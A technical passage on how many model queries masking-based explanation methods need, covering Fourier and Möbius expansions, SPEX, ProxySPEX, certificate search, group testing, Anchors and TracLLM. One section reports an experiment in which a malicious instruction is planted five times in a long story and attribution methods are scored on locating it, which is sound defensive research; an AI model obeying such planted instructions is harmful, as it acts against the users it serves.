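Any function of a mask can be written as a sum over all 2^d sets of features. The term for each set S is a coefficient F(S) times the product of the x values of the features in S. This sum is the *Fourier expansion*, also called the Walsh–Hadamard expansion. F(S) is the average, over all masks, of the output times that product of x values.

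Over random masks with p = 0.5, the products for different sets are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the constant. In the example, the variance is 4 and the three single-sentence terms account for 3 of it, so no additive model can explain more than 75%. The percentage of variance explained, R², is the usual measure of how well an explanation predicts the outputs for random masks.

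Finding all 2^d coefficients takes 2^d queries. Practical methods assume that only s of them are non-zero, or large enough to matter, and that each involves at most t features.

### How many queries an expansion needs

An article of 100 sentences has 100 single features and 4,950 pairs, for a total of 5,050 possible terms. Specifying which 20 of them are active takes about 185 bits. The table compares this case with smaller and larger sets of candidate terms. The last column gives Wainwright's threshold for the Lasso, 2k ln(d − k) + k + 1, with d and k counting terms instead of features.

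| Terms allowed | Candidates | Bits to name 20 | Least squares | Lasso threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 100 | 69 | 101 queries | 196 queries |
| Up to pairs | 5,050 | 185 | 5,051 queries | 362 queries |
| Up to five features | 79 million | 464 | 79 million queries | 749 queries |
| Any number | 10^30 | 1,939 | 10^30 queries | 2,794 queries |

The threshold is only a rough guide here because Wainwright's theorem requires independent columns, and the column for a pair is the product of two single-feature columns. In the table, the information needed still grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. Going from pairs to sets of up to five multiplies the candidates by about 16,000 and the bits by 2.5. But a Lasso fit over 79 million columns is a serious computing problem, and a fit over 10^30 columns is impossible.

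Algorithms designed for these expansions avoid listing the candidates. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (2020) reports that existing ones need a number of queries of order

- d·s if the interactions can have any size
- s·t·log d if they have at most t features
- s·t·log d·log(t log d) if they have at most t features and the remaining coefficients are small but not exactly zero.

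Random masks can also provide enough information to determine the function. For functions with two possible outputs, *The List-Decoding Size of Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions* (2015) proves that order d·s·log s random queries are enough, but it doesn't give a fast way to find the function from them.

The budget also depends on which errors are acceptable. In *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026) require the fitted expansion to be accurate on every mask. For s no larger than d, they prove that this takes order d·s queries without noise, ignoring logarithmic factors, and order d·s² with noise. If every interaction of up to t features may be present, it takes order d^t queries without noise and d^(t+1) with noise. Adaptive querying can't improve these orders. If only the average error must be small and t is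 fixed, a number of random queries proportional to log d is enough, according to an earlier result they cite.

These results differ so much because an error can be small on most masks and large on a few. Suppose each of the d single-feature coefficients is wrong by c/√d in the same direction. The typical error on a random mask is c, but on the intact input the errors add up to c√d, or 10c when d = 100. R² measures average error, so a high R² doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for the intact input or for a specially chosen mask. This matters when an explainer searches the fitted expansion for the features whose removal would change the output most.

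### Parity and the cost of finding the answer

Suppose a text contains several negations, and each one reverses the text's meaning. The output is +1 if an even number of them are hidden and −1 if an odd number are. This function, called a *parity*, has a Fourier expansion with a single term, the product of the relevant x values, so no nonzero function is sparser.

Yet simple methods can't find that term from random masks with p = 0.5. Knowing which of any four of the five relevant features are visible doesn't help predict the output, because the fifth still reverses it half the time. Every feature and every pair of features has an average effect of zero. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) describes such data as looking like random noise until the learner has found the whole set.

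Each noise-free random query rules out about half of the remaining candidate sets, so order k log d queries are enough to identify k relevant features among d, as *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) notes. For five relevant features out of 100, 33 queries leave less than a 1% chance that any wrong set fits the answers, and a computer can check all 75 million sets. For 15 relevant features out of 1,000, about 120 queries would be enough, but there are 7 × 10^32 sets, which is too many to check one by one.

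With slightly more than d noise-free queries, the explainer can treat the answers as linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and solve them quickly. This method fails with noise because solving the equations requires adding them, which combines their errors. The algorithm in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* tolerates noise, but needs 2^O(d/log d) queries and about as much time. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) calls it a long-standing open problem whether a computer can find k features in polynomial time from noisy random examples when k grows with d. Researchers widely believe that finding the answer in a practical amount of time takes more examples than are needed to determine it, but they have proved this only for restricted kinds of algorithm.

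This hardness applies to random masks, but an explainer can choose its masks. It can take any mask, switch one feature between hidden and visible, and compare the two outputs. The sign changes only if that feature belongs to the parity. Repeating the comparison overcomes noise, so testing every feature takes order d log d queries. Well-chosen masks can therefore greatly reduce the computing time, even when random masks would provide enough information.

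### SPEX

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use such masks to find interactions in inputs with up to about 1,000 features. The method deliberately makes coefficients collide and then separates them. The four balanced masks described earlier, in which C was visible exactly when A and B were both visible or both hidden, show how this works. For the example function they return 6, 0, 0 and 2. Multiplying each output by x_C and averaging gives

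(6 − 0 − 0 + 2)/4 = 2

which is the coefficient of C plus that of the pair AB, because x_C and x_A·x_B are identical in these masks. Reversing C in all four masks changes the outputs to 4, 2, 2 and 0. The same average, with the original values of x_C, is now

(4 − 2 − 2 + 0)/4 = 0

which is the coefficient of AB minus that of C. The change in size shows that more than one coefficient contributed. The corresponding average for A is 1 both times. The pair BC would collide with A, but reversing C would have changed its sign, so the coefficient must belong to A.

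With its default settings, SPEX does the same on a larger scale:

1. Choose eight random sets of features. Start with the fully hidden input and reverse these sets in every combination, which gives 2^8 = 256 masks.
2. Query the masks and calculate 256 averages of the kind above. Each of the 2^d coefficients contributes to exactly one average.
3. Reverse a further set of features in all 256 masks and repeat. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction contains an odd number of the newly reversed features. About t log₂ d such sets are needed, and SPEX takes them from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code.
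4. If one coefficient dominates an average, use its pattern of sign changes to identify the interaction. A fast decoding algorithm for BCH codes does this without searching through the candidates.
5. Do all this with three different groups of 256 masks. When decoding succeeds in one group, subtract that coefficient from the averages it contributes to in the others. This step, called *peeling*, may leave a single coefficient where there were two, which the decoder can then identify. Continue until no more coefficients can be decoded.

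If 100 coefficients fall at random into the 256 averages in each of the three groups, each coefficient has a 68% chance of being alone in its average in any given group and a 97% chance of being alone in at least one group. Peeling then helps with the others.

The decoder's setting t limits the sum of the interaction's size and the number of wrong signs. With t = 5, it can identify an interaction of three features even if two signs are wrong, but an interaction of five only if every sign is correct. Giving less weight to signs whose averages are close to zero can sometimes correct more errors.

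The number of queries is about 3 × 2^8 × t × log₂ d, or 25,500 for 100 features and 38,300 for 1,000. They are all fixed in advance, so the explainer can run them in parallel. Ten times as many features require only 50% more queries, but the number is already high at 100 features. With that many features and interactions between at most two features, even least squares needs only 5,051 queries.

Kang and colleagues leave theoretical analysis to future work, so there is no proof that this budget is enough. They adapted SPEX from an earlier algorithm that had theoretical support but failed on every problem they tried until they modified it. The main practical difficulty is that real models have many small coefficients, which together act as noise in every average. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the output isn't sparse.

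The tests of SPEX used film reviews and two question-answering datasets, with two small language models. Given the same number of queries, SPEX predicted the outputs for 10,000 new random masks up to about 20% better than additive methods on long inputs. With tens of thousands of queries, chance errors in the additive fits should be small, so most of this difference probably arises because additive models can't represent interactions. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

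The SPEX paper notes that SPEX isn't always the best way to find interactions. When d and t are small enough to list every interaction, fitting a Lasso over the whole list is feasible, and this usually predicted outputs better than existing regression-based interaction scores did. The paper suggests that a refined version of SPEX would choose between this Lasso and its current method according to d and t.

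### ProxySPEX

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the number of queries by exploiting another regularity. They observed that when a set of features interacts strongly in a language model, smaller sets of the same features usually have strong effects too. They took the sets with the largest coefficients, removed one feature at a time from each, and checked how often the smaller set also had one of the largest coefficients. For 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, it did more than 80% of the time on average.

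Some of this hierarchy follows from the choice of expansion. When the output requires A and B together, the Fourier expansion contains x_A and x_B as well as x_A·x_B, all with the same coefficient. When the output requires five features, all 32 of their subsets have equal coefficients. When any one of five copies of a fact is enough, the 31 non-empty subsets have coefficients of equal size. The hierarchy therefore suggests that models combine features in these ways and rarely behave like a parity. Butler and colleagues measured it on expansions found by SPEX, so their result doesn't cover inputs on which SPEX fails.

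ProxySPEX works in four steps:

1. Query the model on random masks with p = 0.5.
2. Fit *gradient-boosted trees* to the outputs. These are a sum of decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the previous ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees, which an exact formula gives without any further queries, and keep the largest.
4. Optionally, refit those coefficients to the original outputs by regression.

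A decision tree suits hierarchical interactions because it splits on one feature at a time. In the three-sentence example, the average output is 3 with A visible and 1 with A hidden, so A is a useful first split. Among the masks that show A, the average is 5 with B visible and 1 with B hidden. Among those that hide A, B makes no difference. Two splits therefore reveal the interaction. With a parity, no first split changes the average, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing a relevant feature over an irrelevant one. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness when trees did poorly on a synthetic function made of ten random five-way interactions without their subsets.

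Butler and colleagues used budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 times d log₂ d, which for 100 features means between about 1,330 and 5,320 queries. They took this scaling from compressed sensing as a heuristic, assuming that the number of non-zero coefficients grows in proportion to d, and they state that the compressed sensing bounds don't directly apply. The experiments used the formula to set budgets for inputs of different lengths, but didn't test whether the number of queries required grows at this rate. If the number of important interactions stays constant as the input gets longer, the formula sets a larger budget than necessary for long inputs. It also grows faster than the budget for SPEX, and at 8 d log₂ d the two are equal at 480 features.

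Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than the Lasso. Its advantage grew with more queries, because the Lasso's accuracy levelled off while ProxySPEX kept improving. SPEX became competitive with the Lasso only at the larger query budgets. On the film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX matched the accuracy of SPEX with about a tenth as many queries. It was about three times as fast as SPEX on the reviews and five times as fast on the captions, including the time to fit the trees.

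About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the trees' accuracy on these two datasets. Many sets of 200 coefficients may predict about equally well, though, so this doesn't show that ProxySPEX found the right ones.

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) presents ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX. ProxySPEX keeps only the largest Fourier coefficients, enough to make up 95% of the total squared size, and converts them into other interaction scores. ProxySHAP avoids the loss from dropping coefficients by calculating those scores directly from the trees. Raising the cut-off in ProxySPEX brings its results closer to ProxySHAP's, but the conversion then takes much more computing time.

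Other models may also replace trees. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) tested TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from small tables, on synthetic functions with few Fourier coefficients. TabPFN captured the interactions more accurately than ridge regression, random forests and other standard models. The functions were built to satisfy the sparsity assumption, so the results don't show how well TabPFN would work on a language model's outputs.

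### Other ways to describe interactions

The Fourier expansion needs four coefficients, including the constant, to express that A and B work only together, while the *Möbius expansion* needs just one. It uses products of the original zeros and ones, so the three-sentence example is 4·z_A·z_B + 2·z_C. Each coefficient is the amount a set of features adds when all of them are visible, beyond the contributions of its smaller subsets. In the film review "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" each have a negative coefficient, and the pair has a strongly positive one.

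Neither expansion is always shorter. Five copies of one fact produce 31 non-zero Möbius coefficients, and so does a parity of five features, not counting the constant term.

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) find Möbius coefficients by combining collisions and peeling, as SPEX later did. They prove that order d·s queries are enough if the active interactions are drawn at random from all possible sets of features, and order s·t·log d if they are drawn at random from sets of at most t features. The second result relies on masks from group testing. Real interactions are unlikely to be random, and under the first assumption, a typical interaction in an input with 100 features would involve about 50 of them.

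*Learning to Understand* reports evidence for sparsity from three tasks with about 20 features each, where almost perfect predictions took up to a few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients. That is a small fraction, but it can still require many queries. With s = 2,000 coefficients, t = 5 and d = 20 features, s·t·log₂ d is about 43,000 queries.

Noise is a more serious problem. A Möbius coefficient for k features is a sum of 2^k outputs with alternating signs, so if the noise in each output has standard deviation σ, the noise in the coefficient has standard deviation 2^(k/2)σ. For five features this is 5.7σ. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so its noise shrinks as the number of queries grows. The SPEX team, which included several of the same researchers, reported that the Möbius algorithm failed in practice for this reason. An explainer can still fit a Fourier expansion first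 and convert the result, as SPEX and ProxySPEX do.

Proofs for models with pairwise terms are older. In *Algorithms for Learning Sparse Additive Models with Interactions in High Dimensions* (2017), which expands work first presented in 2016, Tyagi, Kyrillidis and colleagues study smooth functions of continuous inputs that are sums of terms with one or two variables. If k of the d variables matter and each belongs to at most ρ pairs, order kρ(log d)² noise-free queries are enough to identify every relevant variable and pair. With Gaussian noise, one of their two general algorithms needs order ρ⁵k²(log d)⁴ queries and the other needs order ρ⁵k⁵(log d)³.

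These algorithms query the function at a point x and at small distances on either side of it, in a random direction v. The quantity

[f(x + 2μv) + f(x − 2μv) − 2f(x)] / 4μ²

approximates a weighted sum of the function's second derivatives, including those that mix two variables, so a sparse recovery method can find the pairs that interact. Dividing by μ² also magnifies noise, which helps to explain the larger budgets. A mask can't move a feature by a small amount, so the result doesn't carry over directly. The equivalent test for two features compares four masks, with both visible, each one alone, and neither.

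### When interactions are worth the cost

An additive fit is often enough to find which features matter. In the three-sentence example, it gives A and B clear weights even though neither affects the output without the other. When estimating Shapley values, pairing each mask with its opposite removes the error from pairwise effects without identifying the pairs, as described earlier.

Interactions are more useful for predicting the effect of removing several features at once. In the example, removing A, B or both lowers the output by 4, but the additive weights imply that removing A alone lowers it by only 2. When two features are copies of the same fact, removing one does nothing and removing both has the full effect. The sign of the interaction distinguishes these two cases, which additive weights can't do. Interactions can also reveal a feature whose additive weight is zero because its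 effects cancel.

Some interactions disappear when the output is measured on a different scale. If A and B each multiply the probability of an answer by four, the probability rises from 1% to 4% with either one alone and to 16% with both. This is a strong interaction in the probability, but the two effects add in the log probability. Changing the scale requires no extra queries, so it makes sense to try it before using a larger model.

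The R² of an additive fit on new masks, compared with the noise level, shows how much modeling interactions could improve the fit. If the additive fit explains 95% of the variance, all interactions together account for at most 5%. But that figure applies to inputs with half of their features hidden, and some interactions found there may be reactions to fragmentary text. An interaction that matters for the intact input can also be nearly undetectable at p = 0.5 if it needs many features to be present together.

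There is still little evidence that interactions help people. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations compared with SPEX were flat lists of relevant text, which don't record how the parts combine. It also argues that SPEX does not produce hypotheses for improving a model's reasoning. In one case study, Kang and colleagues used SPEX to examine why GPT-4o mini failed a modified trolley problem in 92.1% of runs. They found a negative interaction between both uses of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". They suggested that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle, but did not test whether changing those words would correct the answer.

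Butler and colleagues applied the same mathematics to a practical decision about parts of a model instead of parts of an input. They chose which of 96 attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, to remove from a language model. With 5,000 queries, removing the heads selected using ProxySPEX left the model more accurate on held-out history questions than removing those selected using the Lasso. There were only 111 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of between four and five percentage points.

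For a 100-sentence article, an additive fit takes roughly a few hundred queries, ProxySPEX a few thousand and SPEX more than 20,000. A compromise that takes fewer queries than ProxySPEX is to pick the ten highest-scoring sentences from an additive fit, keep the other 90 visible and query all 1,024 combinations of the ten. This reveals every interaction among those ten near the intact input, but it misses any sentence whose separate effect was too small to reach the top ten.

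## Choosing each query after seeing the last answer

The compromise just described for the ferry article is *adaptive* because the explainer uses the first answers to decide which ten sentences to test further. An explainer can be even more adaptive by choosing each mask after seeing the answer to the previous one.

The counting bound still applies, so naming five sentences out of 100 takes at least 27 yes-or-no answers however the explainer chooses its masks. An adaptive explainer can, however, skip queries whose answers it could have predicted. The sharpest results on adaptive querying concern certificates, which are sets of features that fix the output whatever happens to the other features.

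### Monotone models

Suppose the output is yes or no, such as whether the original answer remains more likely than not. A model is *monotone* if showing it more features never turns a yes into a no. The ferry example is monotone because no sentence has a negative weight.

In a monotone model, one query is enough to check a certificate for a yes. If the model outputs yes when only the features in a set S are visible, it also outputs yes when any other features are visible too. Without monotonicity, the explainer might have to try every combination of the remaining features, which for a set of three sentences out of 100 means 2^97 masks.

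*The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that Angluin published in 1988. The search starts with every feature visible and hides them one at a time. If the answer stays yes, the feature stays hidden. If the answer changes to no, the search shows the feature again and never retests it, because a feature that is needed when more is visible is also needed when less is visible. This takes d queries, one per feature.

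If the search goes through the ferry article from sentence 1 to sentence 100, it can hide sentence 12, which lowers the log-odds from 4 to 1, but it then has to keep sentences 31, 47, 68 and 90. If it goes from sentence 100 to sentence 1, it keeps sentences 12, 31 and 47. The two sets differ in size, but both are *minimal* certificates, meaning that the model would no longer answer yes if any one of their sentences were hidden too. In either direction, nearly all of the 100 queries confirm that a sentence isn't needed.

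### Finding a certificate by binary search

Gupta and Manoj (2022), in *An Optimal Algorithm for Certifying Monotone Functions*, found a way to skip unneeded features. We number the features from 1 to d and assume that the model outputs yes on the full input and no when every feature is hidden. A is the certificate so far, and it starts empty.

1. Find the smallest s for which features 1 to s, shown together with A, give a yes.
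2. Add feature s to A.
3. Query A alone. If the answer is yes, return A. Otherwise, go back to step 1 and consider only the features before s.

Step 1 can use binary search because lengthening the list of visible features can change the answer from no to yes but never from yes to no. Each query therefore halves the range of possible values for s.

Suppose there are 16 features and the model answers yes only if features 6 and 11 are both visible.

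| Query | Features shown | Answer | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–8 | no | s is in 9–16 |
| 2 | 1–12 | yes | s is in 9–12 |
| 3 | 1–10 | no | s is 11 or 12 |
| 4 | 1–11 | yes | s = 11, so add 11 |
| 5 | 11 | no | 11 is not enough alone |
| 6 | 1–5 and 11 | no | s is in 6–10 |
| 7 | 1–8 and 11 | yes | s is in 6–8 |
| 8 | 1–7 and 11 | yes | s is 6 or 7 |
| 9 | 1–6 and 11 | yes | s = 6, so add 6 |
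| 10 | 6 and 11 | yes | return {6, 11} |

Hiding features one at a time from 16 down to 1 gives the same certificate after 16 queries. The two methods always agree when they use this order, because the shortest list that gives a yes is what remains after hiding as many features as possible from the end.

### Why so few queries are enough

For certificates, k has a different meaning from the size of the support. Every masked input has a smallest certificate for its own output, and k is the largest of these sizes over all 2^d masks. Gupta and Manoj's algorithm then needs at most

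k(log₂ d + 1)

queries, with log₂ d rounded up, in addition to the full and fully hidden inputs. The proof has three parts.

Each round adds one feature. It uses log₂ d queries for a binary search over at most d positions, plus one query to check A.

*The result is minimal.* When the algorithm adds feature s, it has established that A and all the features before s give a no if s is hidden. Every feature it adds later comes from before s. Removing s from the final certificate therefore leaves a subset of a set that gave a no, and by monotonicity that subset also gives a no.

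*A minimal certificate has at most k features.* When only the final set A is visible, the model outputs yes. By the definition of k, keeping some set of at most k features as they are, visible or hidden, guarantees that output. Showing only the visible features in that set therefore also gives a yes. Since A is minimal, those visible features must be all of A, so A has at most k features and the algorithm stops after at most k rounds.

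For 1,024 features and k = 5, the limit is 5 × (10 + 1) = 55 queries, compared with up to 1,024 for one-at-a-time removal. The counting bound shows that no method can guarantee success with fewer than 44, so a better method could lower the limit by at most 11. In the ferry article, the algorithm finds sentences 47, 31 and 12, in that order, with at most 21 queries. The algorithm doesn't require k in advance.

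If the output is a number, Gupta and Manoj run the algorithm twice, once to certify that the output can't fall below its original value and once to certify that it can't rise above it. The two certificates together have at most 2k features. If the original input has no masked features, a monotone output can't rise, so one run is enough. In the noise-free ferry example, keeping the log-odds at exactly 4 requires all five driving sentences, so this version finds the whole support in at most 37 queries.

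### What happens under weaker assumptions

Blanc and colleagues had posed the problem and proved most of the lower bounds. Their own algorithm for monotone models needs on the order of k⁸ log d queries. It finds the keep probability at which the model is equally likely to output yes or no, fixes the feature with the most influence at that probability, and repeats. With k = 5, k⁸ is 390,625, so for 1,024 features, removing them one at a time would take fewer queries. Gupta and Manoj's algorithm closed the gap between k⁸ log d and the lower bounds.

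| Model and queries | Needed, in order of magnitude | Known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone, any masks | k log d | k(log₂ d + 1) |
| Monotone, changing one feature at a time | d | d |
| Monotone, random masks with p = 0.5 | 2^k + k log d | order 2^k · k log d |
| Any model, any masks | 2^k + k log d | order 2^k · k log d |

The minimum of k log d is a version of the counting bound. If the output requires k particular features, each choice of those features needs a different certificate. Blanc and colleagues extend the argument to explainers that may return a longer certificate of ℓ features. With q queries, the chance of success is at most 2^q · C(ℓ, k)/C(d, k). For 1,024 features and k = 5, accepting a certificate of 20 features, four times as long, lowers the minimum only from 44 queries to 30.

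The second row covers any *local search*, which starts from the full input and forms each new mask by changing one feature of a mask it has already tried. Suppose a single unknown feature determines the output. After q queries, a local search has hidden at most q − 1 features. Unless that feature is among them, every answer has been yes, and the search has ruled out only the features it hid. With 1,024 features, 100 queries find a one-feature certificate less than 10% of the time. Binary search needs ten queries because it hides half the remaining candidates with each query.

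Outputs that require all k features together are the difficult case for random masks. As with the five jointly required sentences described earlier, an explainer that uses far fewer than 2^k masks at p = 0.5 usually gets "no" for every mask. If the explainer knows how the features combine, it can still choose its masks in advance and avoid this problem by using a higher keep probability, but an adaptive search doesn't require this knowledge.

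Without monotonicity, even choosing masks adaptively doesn't remove the factor of 2^k. Suppose the output is yes only when k particular features match one pattern of visible and hidden. If that pattern is random and unknown, each query has only a 2^−k chance of matching it, however the explainer chooses the query, and every answer is no until one matches. Finding a match takes at least about 1,000 queries for k = 10 and a million for k = 20.

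The matching method is simple but slow to compute. It queries random masks, then checks every set of k features and discards a set if any mask that showed all its features gave a different answer from the full input. For 1,024 features and k = 5, Blanc and colleagues' formula gives a 95% chance of success with about 1,040 queries, but there are 9 trillion sets to check.

### The shortest certificate for one input

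The definition of k as a worst case over all masks determines what the algorithm can guarantee. In the ferry example, the full article has a certificate of three sentences, but a masked version showing only sentences 31, 47, 68 and 90 requires all four, so k is 4. If the algorithm worked from sentence 100 to sentence 1, it would return those four sentences instead of the shorter certificate.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose the model outputs "yes" if sentence A is visible or if 50 other sentences are all visible. If A comes last in the ordering, the algorithm returns the other 50.

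Guaranteeing the shortest certificate for a given input can take millions of queries. Gupta and Manoj construct a monotone model that outputs no if fewer than k features are visible and yes if more than k are. If exactly k are visible, it outputs yes only for one secret set. That set is the shortest certificate for the full input, and each wrong guess rules out only the set guessed. With d features, any algorithm needs at least C(d, k)/2 queries in the worst case to find the secret set with a probability of more than one half. For d = 100 and k = 5, that is 37.6 million queries. Any six features also form a certificate, so in this example those queries shorten the certificate by only one feature.

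The algorithm favours features near the start, so an explainer can still improve its chances by putting the highest-scoring features from an additive fit first. For an additive model with known, positive weights, sorting from highest to lowest weight always gives the shortest certificate, because the top features have the largest total of any set of that size. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses this kind of binary search for networks with an additive structure. It finds a smallest sufficient explanation with on the order of log d checks instead of d, though each check must prove that a set is sufficient and may take more than one model run.

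### Group testing

If the output requires all k features, or if any one of k copies is enough, the explainer can use methods from group testing. According to *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* (2013), repeated binary search over all the remaining items works but is inefficient because each search starts with large groups that almost certainly contain a relevant item. The first few answers therefore provide little information.

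Hwang's *generalized binary splitting* starts with smaller groups. In the version in *Group Testing* (2019), each group has m = 2^s items. A negative test eliminates all m of them. After a positive test, s more tests find one relevant item. The total is therefore at most about

k(s + 1) + d/m.

For 1,024 features with k = 5, using groups of 128 takes at most 48 tests, compared with at most 55 for Gupta and Manoj's algorithm. The minimum for any method is 44. Choosing the group size requires a rough idea of k, and the method works only when every relevant feature has the same effect on the answer.

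Tests chosen in advance can do almost as well as adaptive ones if few features matter and a small chance of error is acceptable. Including each feature in a test with probability 1/k, where k is the number of relevant features, is enough to keep the number of tests on the same order, according to *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery* (2014). Adapting helps more if the tests must work for every possible set of relevant features.

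Choosing queries adaptively also helps when a fixed share of the features matters. According to *Group Testing*, no set of tests chosen in advance can do better on large problems of this kind than testing each item separately. If 500 of 10,000 pixels matter and each responds like an item in a group test, tests chosen in advance need about 10,000 queries. Adaptive splitting with groups of 16 needs only about 3,100, close to the counting bound of 2,860. The advantage shrinks as the share of relevant features grows. Hu, Hwang and Wang conjectured that when at least a third of the items are relevant, testing them one by one is the best strategy.

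### Anchors

Real models are rarely exactly monotone, so a practical method may have to accept a certificate that holds only most of the time. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) define an *anchor* as a set of features that preserves the prediction with at least 95% probability when the other features vary at random. For text, they replace the other words with similar words of the same part of speech. For images, they put another image in place of the hidden segments.

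The search builds an anchor from the bottom up:

1. Start with an empty set.
2. Make a list of candidates by adding each remaining feature to the current set.
3. Estimate how often each candidate preserves the prediction, and keep the best.
4. Repeat until a candidate passes the 95% threshold with high confidence.

The method calculates a confidence interval for each candidate and takes new samples only from the current best candidate and the rival with the highest upper limit. This avoids wasting queries on clearly worse candidates. Sampling stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than a tolerance of 0.1 above the best candidate's lower limit. To reduce the risk of a bad early choice, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the ten best candidates at each step.

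They report that explanations took from a few seconds to a few minutes but give no query counts. We can still calculate a lower limit. Even if every sample preserves the prediction, it takes 59 samples to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 95%. The search must also sample every candidate at least once, so each step takes a number of queries proportional to d. For 100 sentences, an anchor of three sentences needs at least 297 queries before any repeats. This is more than the 21 that binary search needs on the ferry article because the anchor search doesn't assume monotonicity.

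Building up from nothing may also add irrelevant sentences, which the search never removes. Suppose the output requires five sentences together, and sampling hides each unfixed sentence half the time. With no sentences fixed, a sample preserves the output with probability 1/32. Fixing a required sentence raises this to 1/16, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 1/32. The difference is about three percentage points, well within the tolerance of 0.1, so the search may choose the irrelevant sentence. Telling the two apart reliably would take several hundred samples of each candidate.

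By default, the `alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base` module in Seldon's open-source library Alibi keeps only one candidate per step, so the search can't recover from a bad choice. The module takes samples in batches of 100.

Anchors can also be long. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicted with only 57% probability that a person earned more than $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction contained nine of the 12 attributes. Near a decision boundary, almost any change reverses the prediction, so a short certificate may not exist.

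### From coarse to fine

Another adaptive strategy is to score large pieces of the input, discard those that don't seem to matter and divide the rest. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does this to find which passages in a long text led to a language model's answer. The user chooses K, the number of passages to return. TracLLM halves the text repeatedly until it has more than K groups. It then scores each group, keeps the K with the highest scores and halves those, repeating these steps until only single passages remain.

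The scores can be estimated Shapley values. For each estimate, the method puts the groups in a random order, adds them one at a time and records how much each raises the probability of the answer. With 200 passages and K = 5, one random order at every level takes at most 58 queries, compared with 200 for scoring all the passages directly. With 10,000 passages, it takes at most 118. Later queries are also shorter because they leave out the discarded text.

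Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that their method, when it uses exact Shapley values, finds all the relevant passages if there are at most K of them and the answer requires either every one or any one of them. In both cases, a group's score is positive if it contains a relevant passage and zero otherwise. At most K groups can have positive scores, so the method keeps them all. The proof doesn't cover effects that cancel within a group, which can make a coarse group look irrelevant.

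In one test, they inserted a malicious instruction into a long story five times and used the methods to find the passages that contained it. The stories averaged 18,409 words, or about 184 passages of 100 words, which gives the approximate query counts below.

| Method | Queries | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show each passage alone | 184 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 5 |
| Hide each passage in turn | 184 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 464 |
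| Shapley values, five random orders | 920 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1,043 |
| ContextCite | 500 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 648 |
| TracLLM | not given | 0.96 | 0.84 | 645 |

Precision is the share of returned passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method returned. TracLLM found more of the malicious passages than ContextCite in the same time. Hiding one passage at a time failed because four copies of the instruction remained each time.

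However, showing each passage alone worked almost as well as TracLLM and took less than 1% of the time. Each copy of the instruction could produce the answer by itself, so there was no need to search for combinations. Wang, Zou and colleagues point out that this method fails when the answer depends on several passages together, but the attacks in their main comparison don't generally require that. Query counts alone also don't predict running time. Hiding each passage in turn takes the same number of queries as showing each alone, but it took 86 times as long because nearly the whole story was visible in every query.

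Similar methods exist for images. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) divides an image into γ parts, queries every combination of them and continues only with the relevant parts. Each relevant cell lies in about log_γ d larger regions, and each region takes 2^γ queries, so the total is at most

2^γ · k · log_γ d

where k is the number of relevant cells. For a grid of 64 × 64 cells divided into quarters, this is 96 queries per relevant cell, or 960 for ten cells. If 5% of the cells matter, the limit rises to nearly 20,000, more than the 4,096 queries needed to hide each cell once. The true cost is lower when relevant cells are adjacent, because they share the larger regions.

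*Believe The HiPe* (2021) divides only regions that score above the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores so far. It reports better maps than RISE with far fewer masks, and a speed about ten times that of existing methods. It needs fewer masks partly because the threshold is high, which also makes weak features easy to miss. If single sentences of the ferry article received scores equal to their weights, the threshold would be 1.5, and sentences 68 and 90 would fall below it.

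Grouping can also save queries without any search. According to *Explaining Black-box Model Predictions via Two-level Nested Feature Attributions with Consistency Property* (2024), the SHAP library can cluster features in advance and mask a whole group at a time.

### When showing more can lower the output

Suppose sentence 95 of the ferry article says that the ferry kept most of its passengers after the bridge opened, and has a weight of −3. The full article still gives a yes, with log-odds of 1. Gupta and Manoj's algorithm would still return sentences 12, 31 and 47, which give log-odds of 2 when shown alone. But adding sentence 95 lowers the log-odds to −1, so these three sentences are no longer a certificate. A certificate now has to include all five driving sentences, so that the answer stays yes whether or not sentence 95 is visible.

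Removing features until no more can go doesn't solve the problem either. *Certification with an NP oracle* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) cites a family of non-monotone functions in which every input has a certificate of order log d features, but some minimal certificates have a length proportional to d. A search that stops when it can't remove any single feature may therefore return one of these long certificates. The paper also gives an algorithm that finds reasonably short certificates for any function, but it needs a complete description of the function and a solver for hard logical problems, so an explainer that can only run the model can't use it.

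### Errors and waiting time

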